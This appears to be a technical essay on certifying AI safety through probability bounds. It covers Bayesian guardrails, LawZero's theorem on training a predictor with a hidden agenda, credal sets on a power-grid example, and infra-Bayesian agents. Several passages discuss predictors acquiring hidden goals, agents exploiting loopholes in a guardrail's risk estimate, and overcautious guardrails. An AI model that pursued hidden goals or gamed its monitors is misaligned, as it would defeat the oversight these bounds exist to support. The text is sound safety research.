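Suppose the grid's injury log stops working, and the theory about harm gives each of ten blackouts a 90% chance of injuring somebody. Each blank entry in the log then cuts that theory's odds by a factor of ten. If the two theories started with equal probability, the theory about harm would end with a posterior of about 10⁻¹⁰, and would drop out of the set even with α at 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

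Bengio and colleagues propose preventing the first failure. If α is small enough, both theories are very likely to be in the set as long as the log has worked. If tampering with the log also counts as harm under the theory about harm, the worst-case rule can block any action that would tamper with it. The rule is useful here because it can block the action even if the theory about the log has a much larger posterior. This approach does not help if the log breaks by accident, and someone still has to make sure that tampering counts as harm.

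A published probability can also affect the event it describes. If the grid's operators relax after reading that harm is unlikely, harm may become more likely. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers a founder who asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed. An answer of 0.1 might come true because it discourages investors, and an answer of 0.9 because it encourages them. Heitzig doesn't want the AI to choose between such answers, since a capable system could learn to choose the outcome it prefers. His AI instead reports the smallest set of probabilities that contains exactly those that could result when readers act on all or part of the set.

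### Too much caution

A guardrail that rejected every action would satisfy Proposition 4.5. Bengio and colleagues say that showing their bound does not greatly overestimate harm is an open problem, because some simple theories that wrongly predict harm from safe actions can remain even with a very large dataset. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour.

The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the human to choose. In a toy example with about half a million models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴, it learned to recommend restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the human about 487 times on average, and no client left. A tiny α is therefore practical when the human's choices quickly rule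 out wrong models. The theorem that limits the number of questions is far too weak to show this, because its limit grows with the cube of 1/α, which is 10⁴² here. Rare harms are a much less favourable case, because ordinary operation provides little evidence to distinguish the theories.

Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) achieves similar caution by averaging over theories instead of relying on the most cautious one. The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. Once the agent has regularly received high rewards, it has little to gain from unfamiliar plans and a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below, and also at random times, which become less frequent.

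Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. Over T steps, the number of steps at which it does noticeably worse grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). They also show that, with high probability, the agent acting alone will not cause any sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused one of that kind. These results partly solve the problem of overcaution, but they require mentors who know a safe action in every situation, and they still assume that the true environment has a positive prior.

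### Theories that the search misses

So far, the guardrail has had an exact posterior. In practice, a neural network would estimate it, and Bengio distinguishes three kinds of error. The network may get the weights slightly wrong, in which case further training and a margin for error can help. It may include false theories, which usually makes the guardrail more cautious than necessary. The dangerous error is to miss a plausible theory, because a network that gives a theory almost no weight will almost never sample it, so the mistake is likely to go undetected.

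Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that improving the estimate requires more computation but not unlimited data. This is true for Proposition 4.5, which holds for any amount of data, but not for Proposition 3.3.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior. If α is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the leading theory has a posterior probability of 0.90, the set could contain about 200 million theories. Drawing a particular theory with a posterior probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ would take about two billion samples from the posterior, on average.

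Bengio suggests sampling theories on the assumption that the action causes harm, which favours the theories that predict it. Suppose harm is certain under the remote theory and has a probability of 1 in 10 million under all the others combined. The remote theory would then appear in about 1 in 200 draws. This is a large improvement, but it relies on the network having learned the right distribution over harmful theories, which is where a missing theory matters most. Bengio therefore recommends a wider search than one based only on the network's estimates.

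Kirschner and colleagues offer a partial remedy for inaccurate weights. They keep each theory that has predicted the data at least δ times as well as the network's successive predictions did. Their guarantee holds even when the network approximates poorly, because worse predictions lower the threshold and leave more theories in the set. But the guardrail still has to find the most dangerous theory in that set. Bengio and colleagues warn that the agent proposing the actions may learn to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate, in which case it would tend to propose actions whose dangers the search had missed.

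## A bound in which the probability ranges over training runs

A guardrail that runs on a neural network depends on which network training produces. LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Bengio, has published a theorem that bounds the probability of getting a dangerous one. This probability ranges over training runs. If developers trained the network repeatedly, with new random starting weights each time, at most the stated share of runs would produce a dangerous network at any given step. This share is a different quantity from the chance of harm per year.

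The theorem comes from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, and LawZero announced it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The predictor is a network that answers questions with probabilities. Its developers train it to match the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset, and they never reward it for what happens after people read its answers. The worry is that it might still pick up a hidden goal before its answers get close to the posterior, and then mislead the guardrail.

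### What counts as dangerous

Before it releases an answer, the software around the predictor asks it for two probabilities of the harm event H, one if the answer goes out and one if it doesn't. It compares their log odds, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α

where Q is the predictor and α the guardrail's threshold. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor's answer is 55%, and it gives harm a 30% chance if the user learns this. If the chance would otherwise be 1%, releasing the answer raises the log odds by about 3.7, so a guardrail with α at 0.1 withholds it.

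For small probabilities, a rise in log odds depends almost entirely on the ratio of the new probability to the old one. A tenfold increase raises the log odds by about 2.3, whether it is from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million or from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million. A limit on the rise therefore gives a limit on the probability of harm only if someone also knows how likely harm is without the predictor. To avoid infinite log odds, the definition replaces any probability below a small floor with the floor. With a floor of 1 in 10,000, a rise from 1 in a billion to 1 in 20,000 would count as no rise.

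A predictor is dangerous if its answers over the whole deployment raise the log odds of harm by more than a limit A_safe, compared with never answering. This definition counts all the answers the predictor would release with its guardrail on, and uses the exact posterior to compute the log odds.

This measures a predictor's safety against the exact posterior rather than the world. If the posterior gave the storm theory far too little weight, a predictor could count as safe and still allow actions that cause blackouts in every storm.

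### The theorem and its proof

The loss measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior's, and is zero only if they match exactly. LawZero's researchers divide the range of losses into narrow bands of equal width, so predictors in the same band are about equally accurate overall.

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, among networks with random starting weights.
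- C_bad limits how much training can increase that share. If one in a billion random networks in a band is dangerous and C_bad is 1,000, then at most one in a million trained networks in that band is dangerous.

Write A for the set of dangerous predictors, B for a band, ν₀ for the distribution of predictors before training and ν_t for their distribution after t steps. Then

ν_t(A) = Σ ν_t(A | B) ν_t(B) ≤ Σ C_bad ν₀(A | B) ν_t(B) ≤ C_bad R_shell

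where the sums run over the bands. The first inequality is the definition of C_bad. The second holds because no band has a dangerous share above R_shell before training, and the weights ν_t(B) sum to 1. The theorem also assumes that training never reaches a set of predictors that had probability zero at the start.

The proof would work equally well if A were the set of predictors that are good at chess. Its implications for safety depend entirely on the sizes of the two factors.

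The bound also applies to each training step separately. If one predictor in a million is dangerous at any given step, almost every run of a million steps could still produce a dangerous one at some step. This would matter if engineers looked at the results to decide when to stop training.

For a regulator, this is like the earlier thought experiment in which developers write the software from scratch each time. The deployed predictor is either dangerous or not, and the bound can serve at most as a credence that it is dangerous. If it is, every copy will be dangerous in every year of operation.

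### Are dangerous predictors rare?

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave an informal version of the argument for a small R_shell. Pursuing a goal in a complex world takes many coordinated choices, which a random network is unlikely to make.

The later paper illustrates this with a predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose the chatbot can severely harm 100 healthy users only by influencing them gradually, and that the guardrail would have to wrongly accept 100 messages to each user, for a total of 10⁴ errors. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

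LawZero's researchers say the 1% is only illustrative and warn that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is the actual share of predictors that make the whole pattern of errors. The illustration's result depends far more on independence than on the 1%. If half of all predictors made any given error, the product would still be 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. But suppose one predictor in a million has failed to learn that gradual influence can hurt people. Those predictors could make nearly all 10⁴ errors for that one reason, which would put R_shell at one in a million or more. Neural networks apply what they learn to similar cases, so their errors on similar conversations are probably correlated.

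An even simpler fault would disable the guardrail completely. If a predictor gives harm the same probability whether or not an answer goes out, the log odds never rise and the guardrail releases everything. Such a predictor could be dangerous if it had also learned a lot of chemistry. LawZero's researchers suggest that starting the network with probabilities near 50% may make dangerous errors rarer, if missing a danger requires a low probability of harm. This guardrail can miss a danger without one, because it releases an answer when the probability of harm is 50% in both cases. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) mentions a finding that randomly initialised networks represent very simple functions, and a function that ignores part of a question is simple.

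LawZero partly addresses this by requiring the training objective to give a minimum weight to questions about harm, so a predictor that ignores them has a higher loss. This helps in the bands with the lowest losses, but R_shell is the worst share in any band, including those that training passes through before reaching the lowest ones.

An appendix to the paper gives a geometric argument that doesn't need independence. The argument treats each predictor in a band as a random direction in a d-dimensional space, where m of the dimensions matter for the harm. On average, a share m/d of the squared length of the predictor's error lies in those m dimensions. If d is a million and m is 10,000, the average share is 1%, and by the appendix's formula the probability that the share reaches 2% is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. So if danger requires a share of at least 2%, almost no predictors are dangerous.

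This result relies on all directions being equally common. According to the appendix, dangerous predictors can stop being rare if the harmful errors lie along flat directions, where large changes to a network barely affect its loss. If the typical share were already 2%, dangerous predictors would be ordinary members of the band. The gradual-influence example could be such a case, since one missing piece of knowledge might reduce average accuracy only slightly.

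All of this concerns harm that requires many errors. LawZero says the argument doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. On the power grid, a single wrongly approved switching operation might injure someone. With the illustration's 1% chance per error, R_shell would then be around 1 in 100, and the theorem would give the grid's engineers very little assurance.

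### Does training favour them?

The case for a small C_bad rests on what LawZero calls consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero compares a predictor that can influence events to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then loses the game on purpose. Consequence-invariant training does not directly encourage a predictor to make its predictions come true in this way. Reliably hitting a rare target usually requires feedback about getting closer to it, and this training provides none.

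The formal version uses symmetry. If the prior can't distinguish two futures, training must treat a predictor the same way as its mirror image, in which those futures are swapped. In the paper's example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the predictor's published forecasts influence the direction. A predictor with the symmetry cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it towards −5 as well. But it can steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries a harmful outcome breaks, which the paper doesn't analyse. The argument requires the symmetry only of the training process, since a half-trained predictor will almost certainly lack it.

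Even without a direct signal, training can favour dangerous predictors by accident, and it can reach networks that a random draw would almost never produce. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance of randomly drawing a network that behaves almost exactly like one trained language model with 31 million parameters at about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, which is far smaller than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Much of training's advantage over a random draw comes from reaching lower losses, which C_bad doesn't count, and many other networks would have done equally well. So the estimate doesn't show that C_bad is large, but it does mean that a tiny R_shell is not reassuring by itself.

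*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The volume hypothesis holds that trained networks generalise well mainly because networks that generalise well take up most of the weight space that fits the training data. If training sampled each band in proportion to the weight space it occupies, C_bad would be about 1.

Pakman and colleagues tested the hypothesis on small image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which moves randomly through the possible weights but is biased against combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The bias needed to visit all combinations equally often shows how common each one is. Among networks with perfect training accuracy, those found by gradient training generalised better than typical ones, but this advantage tended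 to shrink as the training set grew from 30 images to 600.

Training had therefore favoured a subset of equally accurate networks, although it never used the test images. C_bad has to limit this kind of accidental preference. The comparison is imperfect, because networks with perfect accuracy can still have different losses, and narrower bands might remove some of the effect. The favoured subset was also desirable, and the trend with more data is encouraging for LawZero. But the absence of a training signal doesn't guarantee that training is neutral within a band.

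LawZero's researchers propose testing whether gradients, curvature or other quantities that the optimiser uses can predict which networks within a band belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set. If they can, training could also favour that set.

### Why nobody can calculate the bound

According to the paper, neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Labelling even one predictor as dangerous requires evaluating its whole deployment under the exact posterior, which is intractable. R_shell also requires the share of dangerous networks among random ones with low loss, but random starting weights practically never give a low loss. C_bad is a worst case over every band and every training step.

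The researchers describe how their claim could be refuted. Developers would record the losses of many random networks and many independent training runs, then search for dangerous predictors in narrow bands, especially those where training spends most of its time. Finding many in one band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, though this inference requires some care because a determined search can find many examples of something very rare.

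Finding no dangerous predictors would not certify the claim. If one predictor in a million were dangerous, a fair sample of 100,000 would contain none 90% of the time, and a search is not a fair sample. Certifying the claim would require either a structural argument, like the geometric one, or calibrated sampling from each band. The Wang–Landau method provides such sampling, but the largest network Pakman and colleagues studied had about 152,000 weights, and they could measure test accuracy directly.

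LawZero describes the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under stated conditions. *The Case for Scientist AI* goes further and concludes that "SAI [Scientist AI] training does not produce a schemer". The theorem doesn't support that conclusion, because its upper limit is the product of two unknown numbers.

### From training runs to harm per year

Suppose that someone had nevertheless established a value r for C_bad × R_shell. Let b be the probability of harm in a year if the predictor never answered. Provided that the floor on probabilities is no higher than b, the probability of harm in a year of operation is at most

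r + e^(A_safe) × b

The first term covers the case in which the predictor is dangerous, with harm counted as certain. If b is 1 in 10 million and A_safe is 1.6, the second term is about 5 in 10 million, so r must be below about 5 in 10 million to keep the total below one in a million.

For r to be that small, the exact posterior must itself be safe when deployed with the guardrail. Otherwise, better training would only bring the network closer to a dangerous predictor. LawZero's researchers list this as a separate assumption. If it holds and the predictor converges to the posterior, they can show without using C_bad that the deployment becomes safe in the limit. That result doesn't establish safety after any particular finite amount of training.

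The guardrail doesn't ensure this safety on its own, because it checks one answer at a time. If 10,000 answers each raised the log odds of harm by 0.001, a guardrail with α at 0.1 would release them all. If the increases added up, the odds would rise by a factor of about 22,000, taking the probability of harm from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 500. The paper suggests dividing A_safe among the answers, which would allow each a rise of only 0.00016. But this works only if the developers can show how the risks of single answers combine, and the paper leaves that to whoever builds a concrete system.

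Finally, the posterior must be right about the world. Both b and the rise in log odds come from the posterior, so they depend on the priors and the list of theories, as the grid's 2.1 in a million did. More training can't correct a mistake in them, because a perfectly trained predictor would reproduce it.

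## Worst-case probability of harm over a set of distributions

Engineers who won't assign weights to their theories can instead certify the upper probability of harm over a credal set. Isaac Levi's *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) and Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) did much to establish credal sets as a way of representing belief.

*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) introduces the idea with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, while the probability of drawing green could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on green, and also to a bet on blue. No single distribution justifies both preferences, because the probabilities of green and blue add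 up to 2/3, so they can't both be below 1/3.

### What the set stands for

For the three grid theories, the lower and upper probabilities of harm were 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. The meaning of these figures depends on what the set represents.

Perhaps one of the theories is true and the engineers don't know which. "Harm below one in a million" then means the harm rate is below the limit whichever theory is true. The engineers can't say this about the grid, because the storm theory might be true. On this reading, the weighted averages in the set are not among the theories that might be true, but including them doesn't change the upper probability.

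The set could also record the opinions of several experts. The upper probability is then the highest probability of harm that any of them gives, and the certificate means that nobody the developer consulted puts it above the limit. This shows only that the experts agree on the limit, and they could all be wrong. Consulting another expert can raise the upper probability but never lower it, so a developer could get a lower figure by asking fewer people. Of the twelve experts whom Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright consulted, three had serious doubts, and the upper probability would have come from one of those three, whatever the other nine thought.

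Levi and Walley were more interested in the possibility that belief itself is indeterminate. Walley explained this in terms of bets. An engineer whose beliefs match the credal set would pay at most 1p for the earlier ticket, which is worth £1 million if harm occurs, and would want at least £100 to sell it. Between those prices, the engineer would neither buy nor sell. On this reading, the certificate means that the engineers would sell the ticket for £1, which a regulator could test by asking them to. No member of the set has to be true, and the worst member only sets the lowest price at which they would sell.

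### A grid with three states

A Markov chain is a model that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In an interval Markov chain, the modeller gives a range for each probability instead of an exact value.

Suppose the grid starts the year in a normal state. Each day, a normal grid becomes degraded with a probability p between 0.001 and 0.002. A degraded grid causes harm the next day with a probability q between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and otherwise returns to normal. Let N(n) and D(n) be the highest possible probabilities of harm within n days for a grid that is now normal or degraded. Both are zero when n is zero, and after that

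D(n) = max [q + (1 − q) N(n − 1)]

N(n) = max [p D(n − 1) + (1 − p) N(n − 1)]

where q and p range over their intervals. With one day left, a degraded grid causes harm with a probability of at most 10⁻⁴ and a normal grid can't cause any. With two days left, the figure for a normal grid is 0.002 × 10⁻⁴, or 2 in 10 million. After 365 rounds, the upper probability for the year is about 73 in a million. Replacing each maximum with a minimum gives a lower probability of about 3.6 in a million.

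As a rough check, multiplying the average number of degraded days a year by the chance of harm on each day gives the same results. At the highest probabilities, the grid is degraded for an average of 0.73 days a year, and each of those days has a 10⁻⁴ chance of leading to harm. At the lowest, it is degraded for an average of 0.36 days a year, and the chance is 10⁻⁵ for each day.

This grid would fail a limit of one in a million even under the most favourable distribution in the set. To pass under the least favourable one, the engineers would have to show that the probability of harm on a degraded day is at most 1.4 in a million.

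### Probabilities that change from day to day

The calculation allows p and q to take new values every day. Researchers often describe this as a game against an imaginary adversary called nature. In *Compositional Reasoning for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2016), for example, nature picks a distribution from the permitted set at each step.

*Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (Bart, Delahaye and colleagues, 2017) compares this with a version in which the probabilities are fixed at the start. It proves that both versions give the same highest and lowest probabilities of ever reaching a given state. The two versions also agree on the grid's first year, because a degraded grid is always at least as dangerous as a normal one with the same time left, so the highest p and q are the worst choice every day. This needs its own argument because the paper's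 result is about ever reaching a state, and the grid is certain to cause harm eventually if it runs forever.

They can disagree when one unknown affects several probabilities. Suppose a contractor follows one of two maintenance routines, and we don't know which. Frequent inspections put the grid into its degraded state more often (p = 0.002) but catch most faults (q = 10⁻⁵). Rare inspections put it there less often (p = 0.001) but miss more faults (q = 10⁻⁴).

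| What nature may do | Highest yearly probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Choose one routine for the whole year | 36 in a million |
| Choose a routine each day before seeing the grid's state | 38 in a million |
| Choose a routine each day after seeing the grid's state | 73 in a million |

Nature reaches 73 in a million by choosing frequent inspections whenever the grid is normal and rare ones whenever it is degraded. A set of models that permits such combinations is rectangular, meaning nature can choose the probabilities out of each state independently of those out of every other state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that when nature chooses after seeing the state, any set of models is equivalent to the smallest rectangular set that contains it.

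If the contractor commits to one routine for the year, the worst case behind the bound of 73 in a million can't happen. The bound is still safe, but it is twice as high as it needs to be. If the weather changes the probabilities daily, a bound for one fixed model could be too low. Grand-Clément gives an extreme example with two states and a reward for staying in the same state. One model always moves the system to the first state, and the other always moves it to the second. Any fixed model, or fixed mixture of the two, yields some reward, but alternating between them yields none.

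Modellers often assume rectangularity to make the calculation feasible. Without it, the day-by-day method above does not work in general. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that finding the best policy is then NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. Grand-Clément proves that even working out the worst case for a single given policy can be NP-hard.

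The assumption also affects how much a controller's learning can improve the bound. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the agent doesn't know which. If the good action stays the same, the agent can try one action, see what happens and choose correctly from then on. If the good action can change every time, past results are useless and the agent can guarantee only half the possible reward. A bound that allows such changes would therefore leave out any safety the controller gains by learning about its grid.

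Škulj (2025), in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains*, distinguishes three interpretations of an imprecise Markov chain. The probabilities may be unknown but fixed, they may change at every step, or they may depend on the whole history. Each interpretation allows all the processes the previous one allows and more, so the upper probability never falls from one to the next. Anyone issuing a certificate has to state which interpretation it uses.

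### Unknowns that appear more than once

In a large model, a modeller can easily treat one unknown as two. Liell-Cock and Staton built a programming language in which the programmer names every unknown probability. Coin flips that use the same name share one unknown bias, and flips that use different names have unrelated biases.

In one of their examples, a fair coin selects one of two branches. A coin of unknown bias then chooses between red and green in one branch, or between red and blue in the other. Green scores 10, blue scores −10 and red scores 0. If the bias is the same in both branches, green and blue are always equally likely and the expected score is exactly 0. If the bias can differ between branches, the expected score can be anything from −5 to 5.

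The same issue arises when a specification compares the probability of harm when the controller runs with the probability when it does nothing, as Ammann wants. Suppose that under the storm theory someone is injured with a probability of 100 in a million if the controller runs and 99.5 in a million if it does nothing. Under a milder theory, the figures are 0.5 and 0.2 in a million. The controller adds at most 0.5 in a million under either theory, so it passes. But subtracting the lowest figure without the controller from the highest figure with it gives 99.8 in a million, because the two figures come from different theories.

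Exact bounds can take a lot of computation. Liell-Cock and Staton's exact method tries every combination of the unknowns' two extreme values, so 40 unknowns would require about a trillion runs. They also offer interval arithmetic, which needs only one run. It never underestimates the upper probability but often overestimates it, because it doesn't account for the fact that the probabilities of an outcome and its opposite sum to 1. Their third method uses gradients to search for the worst case and can stop at a point that isn't the worst. A verifier could safely approve a system using interval arithmetic, but could approve one that should fail if it relied on the gradient search.

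### Dangers outside the set

The upper probability is the worst case only among the distributions in the set, so the true probability of harm can be higher if they all share a false assumption. Under every distribution in the three-state set, a normal grid can't cause harm without a degraded day first. If a normal grid could cause harm directly, with a probability of one in a million per day, the yearly upper probability would be about 440 in a million, six times the calculated figure. Every distribution also assumes that a degraded grid recovers the next day. If recovery took ten days on average, the upper probability would rise almost tenfold. Widening the intervals for p and q would not reveal either mistake.

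Ammann wants systems to monitor whether incoming observations fit their mathematical models. This would help with slow recovery, because a grid that stayed degraded for two days would already contradict the model, but not with direct harm, because the first observation to contradict the model would be the harm itself.

### Arbitrary edges and remote members

Even when the set contains the true distribution, the upper probability depends only on the set's limits. In the three-state chain, it is almost exactly proportional to each of the upper limits on p and q, so an engineer who sets the limit on q at 2 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁴ doubles the result. Operating experience can hardly settle the choice, because showing with 95% confidence that q is at most 10⁻⁴ would require about 30,000 degraded days without harm, which would take at least 41,000 years of operation. People who couldn't justify a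 prior of 0.10 for the storm theory may find it no easier to justify the limits of a range.

A remote possibility also counts as much as a likely one. If the set contains every weighting of the three theories, it includes one that gives the storm theory all the credence. As long as the storm theory doesn't rule out the evidence altogether, no amount of evidence against it removes that weighting, and the upper probability stays at 1 in 10,000. If engineers respond to these worries by adding more and more distributions, the set eventually becomes uninformative. A set that contains every distribution gives harm a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1 for any grid.

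### Sets with confidence levels or weights

Engineers can report several nested sets, with a confidence level for each. Grand-Clément states the basic guarantee as an exercise. If a statistical procedure produces a set that contains the true model at least 95% of the time, then a policy chosen for its worst case over the set will do at least as well as that worst case in reality at least 95% of the time. This holds because the true model, when it is in the set, can't be worse than the set's worst member. The guarantee doesn't require a prior, but a 5% chance that the set misses the true model is far too large to support a total risk of one in a million.

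*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) builds nested sets of models from likelihoods. Each set contains every model that gives the data a probability at least α times as high as the best-fitting model does. When α is 1, the set contains only the best-fitting model, and it grows as α falls. By Wilks' theorem, such a set is approximately a confidence region when there is plenty of data. For one unknown quantity, an α of 0.15 corresponds to about 95% confidence.

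The approximation is poor for rare harm. After ten harm-free years, an α of 0.15 keeps every harm rate up to 0.19 per year, while the exact 95% confidence bound is 0.3. If the true rate were just above 0.19, the procedure would exclude it about 16% of the time instead of 5%.

Löhr and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks that classify images. For each new image, they measure how many similar images the training data contained and use a wide set of distributions if there were few. In a test on photographs, a random picture of a house number, which was unlike the training data, got a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar picture 98.0% of the time. The figure for several ensemble methods was about 97%, so ensembles do not always fail on unfamiliar pictures the way Aldomà and colleagues found. Löhr and colleagues say it is still an open question whether these sets can have formal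 guarantees.

The engineers can also put weights on sets. Suppose they have 98% credence that the harm rate is somewhere between 1 in 100 million and 2 in 10 million, and 2% credence that storms put it somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The weighted average of the upper ends gives an upper probability of 2.2 in a million, and that of the lower ends gives a lower probability of 0.21 in a million. The weights limit the storm theory's influence without requiring the engineers to know its exact rate. But the engineers have to defend the 2%, which brings back part of the problem that led them to use a set.

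### Choosing without a single probability

Comparing an upper probability with a limit is a form of Γ-maximin, the rule that picks the action with the best worst-case expected value. Löhr and colleagues mention two less pessimistic rules. Walley's maximality rejects an action only if some other action is better under every distribution in the set. Levi's E-admissibility keeps an action only if it is best under at least one distribution.

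The earlier choice of whether to buy a £50,000 backup shows how they differ. Harm would cost £10 billion and has a yearly probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000, so the expected yearly loss without the backup is between £100 and £1 million. Suppose the engineers could also pay £30,000 for a partial backup that halves the risk.

| Action | Lowest expected cost | Highest expected cost |
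|---|---|---|
| No backup | £100 | £1,000,000 |
| Partial backup | £30,050 | £530,000 |
| Full backup | £50,000 | £50,000 |

Γ-maximin selects the full backup. Maximality allows all three options because, for any two of them, each is better than the other under some probability in the range. E-admissibility rules out the partial backup because it is never the cheapest of the three. The partial backup costs less than no backup only if the expected loss is above £60,000, and less than the full backup only if the expected loss is below £40,000.

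These rules avoid the pessimism of Γ-maximin by leaving some choices open, which may suit engineers comparing designs. A gatekeeper must either allow or block an action, so it still needs a way to settle those choices. If it blocks whenever the rule leaves the choice open, much of the pessimism returns.

Löhr and colleagues propose an adjustable rule that takes the worst distribution in the set and uses roughly the average of the worst share τ of losses, rather than the average of all losses. With τ and α both at 1, the rule minimises expected loss under the best-fitting model. As α approaches 0, it guards against every possible outcome. On medical images with five levels of artificial corruption, the rule did at least as well in the worst 1%, 5% and 20% of cases as the methods they compared it with. Its average loss was slightly higher when there was little corruption and lower when there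 was a lot.

They also tested the rule on a driving task. A short route to the target crosses three dangerous cells and leads to a crash in about 27% of drives, while a longer route is safe. The agent plans from a fixed dataset with a limited number of observations of each dangerous cell. If the cells are equally dangerous, each causes a crash about 10% of the time, so a dataset with five observations of each of the three cells would contain no crashes 21% of the time.

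An agent that maximised expected reward under its best estimates always took the short route, which was better on average given the rewards in this task. A risk-averse agent with the same estimates also took it as long as the data contained no crash, because it estimated the risk as zero. The agent with credal sets had the same attitude to losses as the risk-averse agent but never crashed, however few observations it had, so the difference was due to the sets.

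### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose environment is too complex for any model they consider to be exactly true. A hypothesis can be a whole set of distributions, such as every process whose daily probability of harm stays below 10⁻⁴. The true process only has to lie somewhere in that set, so nobody has to specify it exactly. This assumption is much weaker than realizability, but a danger that no distribution in the set accounts for would still violate it.

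Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent that works this way. It stores pairs (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale and b is an offset. If f is the reward, each pair gives it the value

λ E_μ(f) + b

The agent scores each policy by the lowest value that any of the agent's pairs gives it, and chooses the policy with the highest score. For an ordinary credal set, λ is 1 and b is 0 in every pair. If f is 1 when there is no harm and 0 otherwise, a policy's score is then 1 minus its upper probability of harm.

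The offset starts to matter once the agent has observed something. Suppose a grid alarm may sound, and if it stays silent the controller must choose between actions A and B. Two theories give silence the same probability but differ on the probability of harm. The table gives the probability of each route to harm, in millionths, as calculated before the agent observes anything.

| | Alarm, then harm | Silence, action A, then harm | Silence, action B, then harm |
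|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Theory 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Before the observation, the worst-case total is 7 for a plan to take A and 9 for a plan to take B, so the controller plans to take A. If the alarm stays silent and the controller then ignores the alarm column, it compares 4 for A with 3 for B and switches to B. Infra-Bayesian updating keeps the alarm column in the offset, so the controller still takes A. The scale also shrinks for any theory that gave the observation a low probability, which lets the controller learn.

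The drawback of this consistency is that harm that can no longer happen still affects the choice between A and B. People who live near the grid and know that the alarm was silent have good reason to prefer B. A value that includes the offset is also not a probability of harm from now on, so a certificate for the coming year could not use it directly.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can also depend on the agent's own policy, which could be useful against attackers who study a controller before they act. Aryal and colleagues test this with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1. The agent correctly took only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, and both boxes when it was below. The agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so the experiment tests how it makes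 decisions but not how it learns.

### What caution cost in the experiments

In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism can reset both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It does so even if the first arm has paid more often, because the mechanism could lower that arm's probability once the agent switches to it. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the ranges would also have chosen the second arm.

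A harder test includes a real trap. One arm pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, that is all it has to learn. In a risky world, the better-paying arm occasionally causes a catastrophe with a reward of −1,000. The reported results imply that each run lasted 100 pulls and that each pull of that arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its world.

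| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% credence in risk | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% credence in risk | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% credence in risk | 1.5% | 0.4 |

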